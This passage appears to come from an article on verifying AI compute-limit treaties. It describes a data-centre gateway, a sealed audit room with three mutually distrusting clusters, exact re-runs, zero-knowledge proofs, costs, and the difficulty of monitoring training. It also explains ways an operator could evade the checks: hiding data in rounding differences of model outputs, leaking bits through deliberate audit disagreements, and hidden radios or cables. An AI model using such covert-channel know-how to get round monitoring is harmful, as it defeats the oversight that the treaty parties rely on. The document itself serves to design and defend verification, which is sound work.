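Cankaya describes how the check could take place without the data leaving the site. A sealed room in the operator's data centre would hold at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the counterpart and one by a third party. Each cluster would receive the stored traffic and the model, confirm that the traffic matches its hash, rerun the computation, and then check compliance with the treaty's rules, such as whether the model was on an approved list. Splitters would copy every result so that all the clusters could compare them, and a result would leave the room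 only if the clusters agreed. One nickname for this arrangement is the Glass Perimeter, because the two sides' electronics meet only through glass fibre.

Any party could stall an audit by making its cluster disagree, much as either maker could lock a chip that has two governors. The accelerators would keep running, though, so a false alarm would harm the operator far less. Each deliberate disagreement could also leak one bit, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance how many disagreements they will tolerate.

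Re-running a large model quickly takes an AI accelerator, which neither side can fully inspect. Cankaya would put a small trusted computer in charge of it. The computer would give the accelerator the inputs but withhold the operator's claimed output, so that a sabotaged accelerator couldn't copy it. The computer would then compare the accelerator's output with the claimed one. The outputs have to match exactly, so the operator would need to record the hardware, software and request grouping used for each answer.

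Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the sealed room. Such a proof shows the counterpart that a computation was correct without revealing the model or the data, so the counterpart's computers would not need to handle the operator's secrets. One system took 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya calculates that 100 such GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the counterpart could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the work of a 200,000-GPU fleet had broken the rules. The main obstacle is that these proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet made them reproduce an accelerator's rounding efficiently.

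### Costs and assumptions

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year of traffic from a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would take about 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre, and better packing could greatly reduce the volume. They expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya's target is for the complete system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

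Nobody has built the gateway. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Existing devices do each of the gateway's jobs separately at full speed, so that speed looks achievable. One open question is how the device should raise an alarm when the two sides' processors disagree.

The largest assumption is that data can leave the building only through the gateway. Someone has to watch for hidden radios, signals on the power lines and unrecorded cables for as long as the agreement lasts. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring who enters, what they touch and how the equipment is wired, using sensors that the counterpart installs. Governors were attractive partly because they would keep a rival's inspectors out of the data centre, but this design lets some of them in.

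The sealed room needs even stricter protection, because the counterpart's computers would handle the operator's model weights there. Cankaya warns that a leak of only a few bits could matter. Instead of trusting the counterpart's code, the operator has to trust the room's walls, filters and guards completely.

The operator could also send out the results of undeclared work by hiding them in the rounding differences of the model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs could send out 40 megabits a second this way, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that the GPUs run at full capacity and that the operator controls every answer. Exact re-runs would prevent most of this leakage.

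### The problem of training

Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for data centres that answer customers' requests. Each answer is a small, separate computation that a few machines can repeat. They would place the recording equipment around groups of a few hundred accelerators, which can serve a model largely on their own.

Training is harder to monitor because thousands of accelerators constantly exchange intermediate results. The monitored group might have to include the whole cluster, and little traffic would cross its boundary until the run finished. Alternatively, engineers could tap the fast links inside the cluster and record a random sample of the traffic. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing whether splitters work well enough at those speeds.

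Checking a training run also means repeating part of it. If the run saves its progress only occasionally, the auditors may have to repeat a lot of work on a comparably large cluster. Newer training methods let groups of machines work separately for longer, which could make the repeated part smaller. Nobody has yet demonstrated an audit that takes advantage of this.

The gateway doesn't count operations, which is a serious gap for the compute-limit treaty, since that treaty restricts training. The counterpart would have to add up the declared work, check samples of it, and infer that the accelerators had no time left for anything else. Cankaya lists the method for this as future work.

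Cankaya also argues that checking a limit on total training compute reveals too little to prevent secret AI development, and wants evidence that identifies every computation. A treaty with broader rules might need that much evidence. If the treaty only limits compute, a governor's signed certificate would expose far less of the operator's work than such evidence would.

### Checking afterwards or blocking in advance

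| | One governor that both sides audit | Governors from rival blocs | Gateway and sampled re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden jobs | Blocks them | Blocks them | Can only detect them afterwards |
| Kill switch | A hidden function could contain one | One maker is enough if two must agree, and two makers if three vote | The gateway can cut the connection but can't stop the accelerators |
| What each side must trust | The shared program, the assumptions of its proof and the chip's circuits | Its own governor, the comparing circuit, the enclosure and the shared specification | Its own computers, the splitters, the physical security and the shared specification |
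| Training limits | Counts operations directly | Counts operations directly | Unsolved |
| Readiness | No complete device | No detailed design | A design made largely from existing parts, with no full prototype |

All traffic passes through the gateway, so whoever supplies the part that rewrites packets could cut the data centre's connection. The operator should supply that part, since the counterpart can check the part's output through a splitter.

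The gateway can't refuse a job, so it depends on deterrence. Cankaya argues that a state will not cheat if the expected loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A cheating state has to evade every check every time, which favours the auditors. The argument is weaker if one secret training run would bring a decisive advantage, because the state might accept discovery once the model was finished.

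Harack and colleagues expect the counterpart to want a short delay before each check and the operator to want a long one, because the operator's secrets lose value with age. A governor avoids this dispute for any rule it can apply before a job starts.

Harack and colleagues think that focused work might produce and deploy off-chip equipment in as little as several months, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. They count a governor that replaces a network card as off-chip. They say, however, that the difficulty, cost and timing of recording all of a data centre's traffic at scale remain open questions.
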